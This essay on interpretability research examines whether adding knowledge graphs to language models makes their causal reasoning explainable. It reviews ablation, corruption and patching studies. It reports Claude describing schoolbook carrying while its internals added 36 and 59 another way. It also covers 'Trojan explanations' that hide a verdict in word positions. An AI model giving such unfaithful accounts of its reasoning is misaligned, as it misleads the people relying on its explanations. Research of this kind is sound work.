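# Explicit and Implicit Modules in Language Models: Whether Combining Them Makes Causal Reasoning Explainable

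## Explicit and implicit modules, and what counts as explaining a model's reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this in training, when a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a very large body of text. People don't write facts or rules into the weights, and can't read facts out by inspecting them. Some designers therefore add a second part that people can read, such as a database of facts, and call the combined system transparent. That claim matters for questions about cause and effect, because someone who asks why a bridge failed or a patient fell ill usually wants the reasons behind the answer as well as the answer itself.

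An explicit module is a part of a system whose contents or steps a person can read. One example is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of the form (thing, relation, thing), such as (heavy rain, causes, flooding). A person who doubts an entry can find it, check it and delete it. An implicit module is a trained neural network whose knowledge is spread across its weights. For example, a network may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without containing a readable entry for that fact. A hybrid system joins at least one explicit module to at least one implicit module, as CARE-CA does by adding facts from a knowledge graph to a language model's prompt.

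### Why nobody can look up a fact in the weights

A network spreads each fact across a great many weights, and each of those weights also contributes to many other facts, so a fact has no single location where it can be looked up. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, showed how much knowledge a network can store this way. They trained Google's T5 models to answer questions without consulting any documents, which they compared to taking a closed-book exam. Their best model, with around 11 billion weights, correctly answered 61.6 percent of the test questions on TriviaQA, a collection from quiz-league websites. They acknowledged that a system that retrieves documents usually gives some indication of what it consulted, whereas theirs "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way", and that they had no means of updating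 or removing a particular fact.

The philosopher Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that there is something definite to find inside such a network. Budding takes up Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which sits between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Explicit knowledge is what an observer can "read off" a system. Conformity is weaker. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs conforms to "pointy ears mean cat", but it may conform equally well to "slitted pupils mean cat", so its behaviour doesn't show which rule, if either, it uses. Tacit knowledge is a structure that produces the behaviour but that an observer can't read off.

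Two networks could both answer "Paris" to twelve differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised each question with its answer, while the other sends all twelve questions through a single shared structure, which Davies calls a causal common factor. Their answers are identical, but altering the right spot in each network would make the memorising network get one answer wrong and change all twelve answers in the other.

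Kevin Meng and colleagues reported a similar experiment in 2022, which Budding analyses. They changed weights in one middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to paraphrased questions mostly changed too, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding rightly calls the evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the tracing method used to identify the layer may not reliably show where a fact is stored. The network may store it in several places.

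Davies himself thought that neural networks could not qualify. The internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and he argued that without some identical feature, nothing guarantees that the same process handles both. Budding answers that modern language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in an internal space, and that this closeness is enough. Most of the support for this answer comes from the editing results, since two inputs could lie close together and still be handled by different processes.

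If Budding is roughly right, explicit and implicit modules differ in whether people can read them, but both can cause a system's behavior. This is awkward for designers of hybrid systems because the unreadable part may produce the answer without using the readable part.

### Two meanings of "explaining causal reasoning"

Suppose someone asks a hybrid system why a town flooded, and it answers "heavy rain". Explaining that answer could mean justifying the claim that rain caused the flood, using rainfall records and river levels, or it could mean identifying what caused the system to make the claim. The cause might be the triple about heavy rain in the knowledge graph, or it might be that "rain" and "flood" often appeared near each other in the training text.

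A system can give a correct justification that played no part in producing its answer. For example, it might answer "heavy rain" when asked why a town flooded, and print the triple (heavy rain, causes, flooding) as its reason. The triple is true, and heavy rain did flood the town. But if the network would have answered "heavy rain" whatever triple it was given, the printed reason is a false account of where the answer came from.

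Philosophers draw this distinction in studying human belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a relation that holds between a reason and a belief only when the person holds the belief for that reason. People often have good reasons for a belief that are not the reasons they hold it. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, add that someone may have good reasons for a belief but hold it because of bad ones, and that this does not make the belief false.

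Claude, Anthropic's language model, showed the same gap when it added 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the model's internal activity during the addition and found two parallel paths, one roughly estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit, which together yielded 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That reply justifies the answer, since carrying the 1 does prove that the sum is 95, but it is wrong about how the model reached it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately.

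The usual terms for this are *faithful* and *plausible*. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who consults a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the judge mistakes a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for the program's real grounds, that may be worse than having no explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of faithfulness as accuracy about the model's decision process, so a sound argument for the right answer can still be unfaithful.

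Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply directly to hybrid systems. First, human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Their approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. Second, they write that when designers call a model "inherently interpretable", that is a claim somebody still has to verify. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable and would prefer to measure it by degrees. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained models to do better on one measure of whether their written reasoning is faithful and found that scores on other measures did not consistently improve, so a single faithfulness score is weak evidence.

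### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, such as from rainfall to river level and from river level to flooding. An intervention changes one part of a system while holding the rest fixed, to see what follows, as when engineers open a sluice to lower the river without changing the weather. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as that the town would have stayed dry if the sluice had been open that night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and determines which counterfactual claims are true, or how probable they are.

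Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, arranged such questions on a ladder, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to research on the internals of language models. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. For a hybrid system, an association, on the lowest rung, would be that the system tends to be right when its knowledge graph contains a relevant triple. An intervention, on the second rung, would show that removing the graph lowers accuracy over a set of questions. A counterfactual, on the top rung, concerns whether the answer to one particular question would have been different without the graph. A user who wants to know why the system gave a particular answer is asking a counterfactual question, which average accuracy does not settle.

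Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about models as close to unverifiable. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, is more hopeful because researchers can set any part of a network to any value. The two views conflict less than they seem to. An experimenter can rerun the same question with one change and observe the result, which a historian studying a flood cannot do. But the rerun doesn't show what other changes, or the same change on other questions, would have done.

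When a hybrid system answers a causal question, one causal graph describes the world, with arrows from rain to river to flood, and another describes the system, with arrows from the question, the stored facts and the network to the answer. Many careless claims about transparency come from confusing the two. A knowledge graph of "causes" relations is a readable description of the world, but only interventions on the system can show how it produces its answer. For example, when Claude was completing a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal activity for "Texas" with that for "California". The output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step of identifying the state helped produce the answer.

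### Four questions and three tests

Four questions decide what an explicit module can explain:

1. Can a person read the module?
2. Does the answer depend on it?
3. Does anything else reach the answer without passing through it?
4. Does it act according to its stated meaning?

Inspection settles the first, but the others need experiments, of which three are basic. Deletion removes the module or its output. Corruption leaves the module in place but fills it with false, random or empty contents, and the experimenter measures how much the answers change. In replacement, the experimenter starts from a corrupted run that gives the wrong answer, restores the correct contents in one module only, and checks whether the right answer comes back.

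Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain what corruption and replacement can each establish. Activation patching, which some researchers call interchange intervention, copies internal states from one run of a network into another. Corruption tests whether the original contents were necessary to keep the answer, and replacement tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If an answer needs both module A and module B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either module is enough on its own, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. An experimenter who runs only one test can therefore miss parts that contribute to the answer.

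Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer corruption to deletion because it is more specific. Deleting part of a network may do damage merely by putting the rest in a state that did not occur in training. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, the grammar and the kind of question the same. A store of facts can be corrupted just as precisely by replacing one true entry with a false one.

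To answer the second question, experimenters have to test the whole route from module to output. An answer can depend on a network's internal state, and that state can depend on a knowledge graph, without the answer depending on the graph. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have lived had there been no boulder. In the same way, a graph can alter a network's internal state on every question without ever altering an answer.

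The third question is about bypasses, which are routes that avoid the module. If a system keeps answering correctly after its fact store is filled with nonsense, the correct information must have arrived some other way. A complementary check is to hold the module's output fixed and vary the rest of the input. If the answer changes, some information is bypassing the module.

A module can mislead readers even when no information bypasses it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied two-stage classifiers in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor gives a verdict based only on those words. The selector could decide the verdict itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks, while a reader who sees those words would naturally assume that their meaning determined the verdict. To test whether the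 positions carried such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg had a separate program predict the verdict from the positions alone. For one system, on film reviews, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This shows that the predictor could have used the pattern, though they grant that it does not prove the predictor did. They use the term "Trojan explanations" for explanations that carry information in a way the reader would not expect.

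### An example with two scores

In an invented example, a system chooses between answers A and B. A neural network gives each answer a text score based on the question, a knowledge graph supplies a graph score, and the system adds the two. Answer A gets 2.0 from the text and 0.9 from the graph, while answer B gets 1.2 from the text and 0.5 from the graph.

| What the experimenter does | Total for A | Total for B | System's answer | A's margin |
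|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 | 1.7 | A | 1.2 |
| Deletes the graph score | 2.0 | 1.2 | A | 0.8 |
| Deletes the text score | 0.9 | 0.5 | A | 0.4 |
| Deletes both | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 |
| Swaps the graph scores of A and B | 2.5 | 2.1 | A | 0.4 |
| Swaps the text scores of A and B | 2.1 | 2.5 | B | −0.4 |

Deleting the graph score cuts A's lead from 1.2 to 0.8, and deleting the text score instead cuts it to 0.4, so the graph contributed a third of the lead and the text two thirds. An experimenter who looks only at the final answer will miss both contributions, because the system still chooses A after either deletion. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against relying on accuracy in exploratory work because many parts usually contribute to a result but few change it alone.

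In the other rows, restoring either score from the tie brings A back, so each is sufficient by itself. The two differ under corruption, where reversing the text scores flips the answer but reversing the graph scores does not.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the standard case, which Mueller borrows from Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, but nobody wants to say that neither rock broke it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that in experiments on networks, unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not show that the altered part had no role.

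In a related pattern called preemption, one cause acts and thereby keeps a second from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whom a lender rejects because she is a woman, before anyone checks her credit, which is also bad. Had Alice been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and still refused. Asking only whether the outcome would have changed therefore leads to the plainly wrong conclusion that the lender did not discriminate. The remedy is to hold fixed the fact that no credit check failed, and then change the gender.

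Language models behave like this too, and then even the margin can be misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three components contribute heavily to producing "Mary", which leads "John" by a margin of 2.57. Removing all three changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup components take over. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. A joint loss well above the sum is a sign that parts are compensating for one another. In the two-score system, by contrast, the separate losses of 0.4 and 0.8 add up exactly to the joint loss of 1.2.

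It is unclear how common the problem is. Mueller thought in 2024 that causes inside networks are usually additive, as in the two-score system, so their effects show up in the margin. He also thought that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Backup components, however, were already well documented. For both cases, Mueller recommends deleting parts in combination as well as singly, and switching on a part that would normally be off to see whether it can produce the behaviour alone.

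For a hybrid system, a null result from one deletion is weak evidence that the explicit module does nothing. A positive result also has limits. In the invented system, the graph does contribute, but "A, because of the graph" would be a poor explanation, since the text score bypasses the graph and supplies most of the lead. The numbers also don't show why the graph favours A. The graph may contain a chain of causes leading to A, or A may just be a common word with many triples attached. To find out, an experimenter could change every "causes" in the graph to "prevents", keep the number of triples the same, and see whether the 0.9 changes.

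## CARE-CA: a knowledge graph added to the prompt to explain cause and effect

CARE-CA is a hybrid system for answering questions about cause and effect. In *Cause and Effect*, Ashwani, Mannuru and colleagues (2024) argue that "uniting explicit and implicit causal modules" improves a language model's causal reasoning, and they claim unusually plainly that it also makes that reasoning easier to interpret. The explicit module consists of ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of everyday facts, and sentences about what would have happened in other circumstances. The implicit module is an ordinary language model such as GPT-3.5. The system combines the two only by adding the explicit module's content to the prompt as text.

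The proposal was partly a reply to Matej Zečević and colleagues, who in 2023 called language models "causal parrots" because, in their view, the models repeat causal statements from their training text without grasping the mechanisms behind them. Ashwani and colleagues hoped that facts from an external source would give the models a more genuine understanding.

### How CARE-CA builds a prompt

Suppose someone asks why a town's streets flooded and offers two answers, "It rained all night" and "The shops closed early". The first part of CARE-CA, the Contextual Knowledge Integrator, searches ConceptNet for relevant facts, such as "heavy rain causes flooding". The Counterfactual Reasoning Enhancer then adds a what-if statement. For example, "If the shops had stayed open, the streets would still have flooded" would help the model reject the false cause. The Context-Aware Prompting Mechanism combines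 the fact, the what-if statement and the question into one prompt, and the language model chooses an answer.

Ashwani and colleagues do not explain how the lookup chooses among ConceptNet's entries, or who or what writes the counterfactual statements. The one prompt they print comes from COPA, a benchmark of short everyday scenarios in which the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects. The premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the candidate causes are that the sun was rising and that the grass was cut.

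The prompt opens with a relevant sentence about how shadows form. The counterfactual statement that follows is that if the grass were on fire, the speaker's shadow "would have been the least of my concerns". This is a joke about priorities and is irrelevant to whether the sun or the mowing caused the shadow. A useful counterfactual would have been that the shadow would still have fallen on the grass if it had not been cut.

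The end of the prompt describes the rising sun as "providing the light that cast the shadow" and the cut grass as "a condition unrelated to shadow formation". If the model received those words, the prompt contained the answer. Ashwani and colleagues present the whole passage as the prompt, but those words may be the model's reply, included by mistake.

### Small gains and some impossible figures

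Ashwani and colleagues lacked the computing power to run CARE-CA on every text-generating model, so they ran it only on the best one for each benchmark. The fair comparison is therefore with that same model without CARE-CA.

| Benchmark | Best plain model | Its accuracy (%) | CARE-CA (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | GPT-3.5 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 2.7 |
| e-CARE | T5 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
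| CLadder | T5 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Com2sense | Gemini Pro | 65.8 | 67.1 | 1.3 |
| CausalNet | T5 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 0.4 |
| TimeTravel | T5 | 63.2 | 69.4 | 6.2 |

CausalNet is the CARE-CA team's own benchmark of 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4. The team held out a quarter of each dataset for testing, so a gain of 0.4 points on CausalNet is about one scenario in 250.

The COPA baseline looks weak. In *CausalEval*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on COPA without a knowledge graph, and it scored 89.8 percent, almost 14 points above CARE-CA. Mistral-7B scored 86.2 percent in their tests and 67.2 percent in Ashwani and colleagues'. Different model versions or test questions might explain some of this, but the two teams' GPT-3.5 scores on CLadder, a benchmark of formal questions about probabilities and causes, are almost identical (52.4 and 52.0). If the plain COPA prompt was poor,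 better wording alone could have produced the 2.7-point gain.

The largest gain, on TimeTravel, comes with figures that cannot be right. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ashwani and colleagues report an F1 of 40.1 for CARE-CA on TimeTravel, but their precision of 20.2 and recall of 13.5 give an F1 of 16.2. Their averaging over three runs can't explain the gap, because F1 never exceeds the average of precision and recall, which is 16.9 here. The e-CARE row has the same fault, since its F1 of 88.8 is higher than both its precision of 84.6 and its recall of 82.9. In their discussion, they also rank CARE-CA below ALBERT, a small older model that scored 68 on TimeTravel, although their table lists CARE-CA at 69.4. These may be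 copying errors, but it would be unwise to rely on the 6.2 points.

### From a readable graph to a transparent answer

The argument for CARE-CA's transparency has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can read the entries in ConceptNet.
2. The language model receives those entries in its prompt.
3. The model's accuracy rises.
4. So the model's reasoning has become more transparent.

The first two premises are true. The third has some support, though the gains are small and the baselines are doubtful. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even if accuracy had risen by 20 points.

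Nobody knows which part of the prompt raised the score. Ashwani and colleagues say they tried ConceptNet first and added counterfactual statements when they saw room for improvement, but they publish no scores for either part alone. An ablation, which removes each part in turn, would have separated their effects. Replacing both with irrelevant sentences of the same length would have shown whether the content mattered.

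Even a clean ablation would show only that the entries help on average, not that the sentence about light sources produced the answer about the shadow. The language model very probably learned about sunlight and shadows in training, and the question itself is also in the prompt, so the model could answer without using ConceptNet. An easy test would be to replace the sentence with a false one, such as "Shadows form when someone cuts the grass", and see whether the answer changes.

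The paper comes closest to testing the explanations in a human evaluation on 100 COPA questions. Evaluators rated the systems' responses for accuracy, coherence, depth of reasoning and relevance, and Ashwani and colleagues report that CARE-CA did consistently better on coherence and depth. They don't give the scores or the number of evaluators. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, such ratings measure only plausibility, and the paper has no other measure of interpretability. CARE-CA was meant to make the model's reasoning easier to understand, but in the limitations section Ashwani and colleagues call for further research to "improve transparency and explain the model's reasoning processes".

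### The case for hybrids at its strongest

The CARE-CA paper is weak, but that doesn't refute the idea behind it. *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding* (Oltramari, Francis and colleagues, 2020) argues that combining knowledge graphs with neural networks could cover the weaknesses of both. People can follow inferences over a knowledge graph, but the graph gives little idea of which inference is likely in a given situation. Neural networks are good at estimating what is likely, but they are hard to interpret and have no natural place for outside facts. Purely symbolic stores of common sense, such as the long-running Cyc project, never became comprehensive because experts had to write every entry.

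I think many designers would agree that repair is the more practical attraction, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets. In *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that tracing an output back through a network of causes makes errors easier to find and correct. A doctor who spots a false entry in a medical graph can delete it without knowing anything about neural networks, an option Roberts and colleagues did not have with T5.

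But correcting the graph works only if the network's answers depend on its entries. If the doctor deletes the false entry and the network gives the same bad advice from memory, the doctor may wrongly believe the error is fixed. The best argument for hybrids therefore depends on whether the network uses the graph to reach its answer and whether anything bypasses the graph. For CARE-CA, there is no evidence on either point.

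Oltramari and colleagues use a question-answering network that learns attention weights, numbers that set how much each ConceptNet triple contributes to the next stage of the calculation. They present the triples with the highest weights as the ones that mattered most to the answer. This is more specific than printing everything in the prompt, but the weights are still internal values, and only deleting or changing a triple would show whether the answer depended on it.

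### When irrelevant sentences seem to help

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also added ConceptNet facts to prompts, but compared several ways of choosing them. For a question about liquor, their program finds the nearest entry in the graph, "alcohol", and picks the neighbouring triple that best matches the question, such as (alcohol, causes, sleep). It then takes a random walk through the graph from "sleep", turning each triple it crosses into a sentence. They tested this on Llama 2 with 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark built from ConceptNet. Accuracy was 56.8 percent without added facts and 59.8 percent with the best combination, which joined one closely matching fact to a two-sentence random walk.

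Kim and colleagues then started the walk from entries unrelated to the question. Three connected but irrelevant sentences gave 57.6 percent, slightly better than no sentences. They conclude that the connections between sentences convey an ability to reason, whatever the sentences are about.

The evidence for that is thin. The improvement is nine questions out of 1,221, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, roughly twice the improvement. Only two of the seven unrelated walks beat the baseline. A more reliable result is that irrelevant facts did more harm when they were not connected to each other, lowering accuracy to between 53.2 and 54.0 percent.

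When Kim and colleagues moved one relevant fact from before the question to after it, accuracy fell from 58.6 to 54.6 percent, a larger change than their best method produced. Adding a graph to a prompt also changes the prompt's length, order and style, so comparing the results with those for the bare question doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the facts.

If irrelevant sentences really do help, that is a problem for transparency. A reader who saw three sentences about an unrelated subject next to a correct answer would learn nothing about why the model chose it. The reader could understand the sentences, and the answer might even depend on them, but their effect would not come from their stated meaning. It is also unclear whether they would help as causal statements, since a random walk through ConceptNet can follow any kind of relation.

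Luo, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Causal Graphs Meet Thoughts*, try to prioritize causal relations. Their system filters a medical knowledge graph down to cause-and-effect links and searches it once for each step of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the system finds no causal path, it searches the full graph. With GPT-4o on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, precision was 85.5 percent for the model alone and 92.9 percent for the full system. A version that searched the graph by correlation, without the causal priority or the written reasoning, reached 91.8 percent, so most of the gain came without the causal part. Luo and colleagues call the results more interpretable but report only precision, recall and F1. They also kept only questions that matched their causal graph, which favours the method.

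### Causal-Audit: an answer calculated from the graph

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, July 2026), from a team at Griffith University, takes a bolder approach in which the answer can come from the graph itself. It takes questions that name a cause and an outcome and ask whether the cause makes the outcome more or less likely. A language model extracts the two variables, then proposes effects of the cause, effects of those effects, and so on, up to four links from the cause. It marks each link "increases" or "decreases" and follows only the two most promising at each stage.

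The audit then checks every link on a path from cause to outcome. A language model judges whether actively changing the link's first variable would change its second, and the link gets a score between 0 and 1. A program multiplies the scores along each path and drops any path that falls below 0.6. It then multiplies the signs along each remaining path, counting "increases" as +1 and "decreases" as −1, so that two decreases make an increase. The results are combined in a vote, with higher-scoring paths counting for more.

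Unlike CARE-CA, Lan and colleagues' system makes the answer depend on the graph by construction when the vote settles it, and anyone can redo the sum. If the vote is close and the language model disagrees with it, however, the system gives the model's answer. The model's input includes the paths, but it also includes the question, and the model can draw on what it learned in training, so its answer may not depend on the graph. Lan and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

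Their worked example concerns Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The question is how a patient's lack of fatigue, aches and discomfort affects the probability of the disease, and the correct answer is "less". Three paths survived the audit:

| Path from "no symptoms" | Effect on Chagas probability |
|---|---|
| decreases overall health, which increases Chagas probability | less |
| increases risk factors, which increase Chagas probability | more |
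| increases risk factors, which increase infection probability, which decreases Chagas probability | less |

The vote gives "less", which is right, but the reasons are wrong. A lack of symptoms doesn't make someone less healthy, good health doesn't make Chagas disease more likely, and a higher probability of infection doesn't make the disease less likely. The two false signs in the first path happen to cancel out. If a doctor corrected the last link of the third path, that path would support "more", and the graph's vote would change to "more", which is wrong. Yet the links on these paths scored about 0.9 to 1.0 in the audit. These high scores are less surprising given that a language model both proposes the links and judges them.

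So the three paths could faithfully explain the vote and still be wrong about the disease. The shadow prompt's sentence about light, by contrast, is true, but nobody knows whether the model used it.

Lan and colleagues measured only accuracy. They used 200 medical questions, 212 science questions and 100 general ones, and took the best of several attempts. On the medical questions, the gain over direct answering ranged from 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B to 39 points for Ministral-3-8B. Some of the plain models did worse than chance (Mistral-7B got 31 percent on the two-option science questions), so part of the gain may come from correcting how the models interpret the questions. Lan and colleagues did not test the method with the audit switched off. The medical answer key records whether a diagnosis is more common among patients with a given symptom, which is an association and doesn't establish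 causation. Lan and colleagues call these labels proxies.

### Replacing the graph to see whether the answer changes

Two other teams tested whether the model uses the graph in its prompt. In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) described a causal graph in words in the prompt, alongside a story with misleading details. Accuracy was 80.7 percent with the graph and 65.3 percent without it. It fell to 60.9 percent when they rewired the graph at random and to 63.4 percent when they shuffled the variable names. The model did worse with a wrong graph than with none, which is good evidence that it responds to the graph's content and not just to the extra text. These figures are averages, not results for single questions.

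Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, used Corr2Cause, a benchmark of questions about whether a causal claim follows from a list of which variables correlate and which are independent. Usually several causal graphs fit the same list. If A and C correlate but become independent once B is known, the arrows may run from A through B to C, from C through B to A, or from B to both. A claim follows only if it holds in every graph that fits. A CPDAG is a diagram that summarises all of these graphs, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph and a plain line where it differs.

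In their method, the model first writes this diagram in a fixed format, then checks the claim against it in a second turn. The open model Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 86.5 with this method, compared with 77.5 when it answered in one turn from the same kind of instructions, averaged over three runs. To test whether an extra turn was enough by itself, they also had the model write its analysis as ordinary prose. Its F1 was then 67.6, lower than the 73.0 it got in one turn in the same set of runs.

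For 192 questions, they then replaced the diagram in the second turn with a different but valid one under which the opposite answer was correct. When the model saw only the diagram and the claim, its answer flipped 90.1 percent of the time. Reordering the entries of the original diagram, without changing their meaning, changed only 1.0 percent of answers. CARE-CA lacks this kind of evidence that the answer to each question depends on the graph and changes in the direction the graph's meaning requires.

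When the model could also see the original list of correlations, replacing the diagram flipped only 28.1 percent of answers, compared with 3.1 percent for reordering. The model does see the list in normal use, so it can answer without relying on the diagram. How much it does so is hard to judge from this test, because the false diagram contradicts the list and a sensible reader might also trust the list. When the two agree, as they usually do, either may be enough to produce the answer, as with Hall's two rocks.

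A check of the diagrams supports the same conclusion. The model's answers were 97.2 percent accurate when its diagram exactly matched the correct one, and still 91.1 percent accurate when the diagram was internally inconsistent. Some of the inconsistencies were unrelated to the claim in question, and in other cases the model may have recovered the answer from the list. A user who finds a mistake in the diagram therefore can't conclude that the answer is wrong, or that correcting the mistake would change it.

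Sun and colleagues limit their claims to abstract deductions of this kind and do not extend them to real causes or questions about interventions. The model also draws the diagram itself. The diagram can explain how the model reached "yes" in the second turn, but the reason the model drew an arrow from A to D in the first turn is still in its weights.

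## Graph networks for question answering: what remains when the graph is corrupted

In CARE-CA, the language model receives the knowledge graph as text in its prompt. An older family of hybrid systems uses one neural network to process the question and a second to process the graph, then combines their numerical outputs. The second network gives each path through the graph a weight, so the designers could offer a more specific explanation than a list of facts. From 2020, other researchers deliberately corrupted these graphs, and the systems often answered about as well as before.

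### Two encoders and a classifier

Suppose the question is why a town's streets flooded, and the possible answers are "heavy rain" and "early closing". For each answer, the system finds the concepts in the question and the answer, and retrieves the ConceptNet triples that link them. A text encoder (a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa) turns the question and answer into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and a graph encoder turns the triples into another vector. A classifier scores the answer from both vectors, and the system picks the answer with the highest score.

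The designs differ mainly in the graph encoder. KagNet, which Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published in 2019, encodes the paths that run from concepts in the question to concepts in the answer. MHGRN, which Yanlin Feng and colleagues published in 2020, handles paths of several links with less computation. Both learn attention weights, like those in Oltramari and colleagues' network, and the path with the highest weight serves as the explanation. For "heavy rain", that path might be the single link (heavy rain, causes, flooding).

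In *QA-GNN*, Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) joined the text and the graph more closely. They added the question and answer to the graph as an extra node and linked it to every concept the text mentions. The network then runs five rounds of message passing, in which each node updates its vector from those of its neighbours, so information travels from the text to the graph and back. To explain an answer, Yasunaga and colleagues traced the strongest attention weights. In one example, these connect "crab" in the question to "salt water" in the answer through "sea" and "ocean".

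People can read that trace, but information also reaches the answer by other routes. QA-GNN's classifier receives the text encoder's vector directly, alongside two vectors from the graph network, so it could score an answer from the text alone. The graph network's output also includes information from the text, because the extra node starts with the text encoder's vector. On CommonsenseQA, the text encoder RoBERTa scores 68.7 percent without a graph, 69.0 with KagNet, 71.1 with MHGRN and 73.4 with QA-GNN. Most of the right answers can therefore be reached without the graph, although it may still contribute to them, as it did in the invented system with two scores.

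### Five ways to corrupt a graph

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested MHGRN and RN, a simpler path-based network. They trained each system on the original ConceptNet and froze its weights before corrupting the graph, so the system could not adapt to the false triples.

Swapping exchanges the relations of randomly chosen pairs of triples. Replacement gives each triple the relation that fits it worst, so that (heavy rain, causes, flooding) might become (heavy rain, made of, flooding). Rewiring keeps the first item and the relation but replaces the second item with an unrelated one. Deletion removes all but ten triples. The fifth method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to find replacement relations that keep the system's accuracy high. It may choose only relations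 that a separate scoring model rates as implausible.

The table gives MHGRN's accuracy in percent. The scores are lower than those above because Raman and colleagues used a smaller text encoder, BERT-Base.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Swapped relations | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Replaced relations | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Rewired triples | 52.2 | 67.0 |
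| Only ten triples | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations from reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector of zeros | 54.0 | 66.4 |
| No graph in training or testing | 53.4 | 62.0 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the system scores 68.0 with the true graph, 67.6 with every relation replaced, and 62.0 with no graph. The nonsensical graph is unlikely to account for the difference of almost six points between the last two scores. The system also scores 67.6 when only ten of more than two million triples remain, so it can hardly be getting much from the triples. It still scores 66.4 with a graph vector of zeros, which deletes the module's output altogether.

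So 4.4 of the six points between MHGRN and the plain text encoder do not come from the graph encoder's output at test time. Training with the graph attached may have improved the text encoder, or the two training runs may have turned out differently by chance. Either way, accuracy on OpenBookQA barely depends on the graph. Individual answers may depend on it more, since gains and losses cancel out in an average.

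On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple corruptions wipe out the whole gain, and three of them push the system below the text encoder alone. Its answers there do depend on what the graph contains. Yet with the graph from reinforcement learning, the system still scores 55.5, which keeps a little over half of the gain. The scoring model gives that graph's triples an average plausibility of 0.31, against 0.94 for the true ones.

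That last result is easy to overstate, because the program was searching for a graph that preserved accuracy, and ordinary nonsense graphs did not preserve it. Still, the graph it found shows that nearly every relation can be wrong while the network keeps much of the benefit. The relation names work partly as a code that the network learned in training, so a reader who takes them at face value may misjudge what the network got from them. For CommonsenseQA, then, the answer depends on the module, but the module may not act according to its stated meaning.

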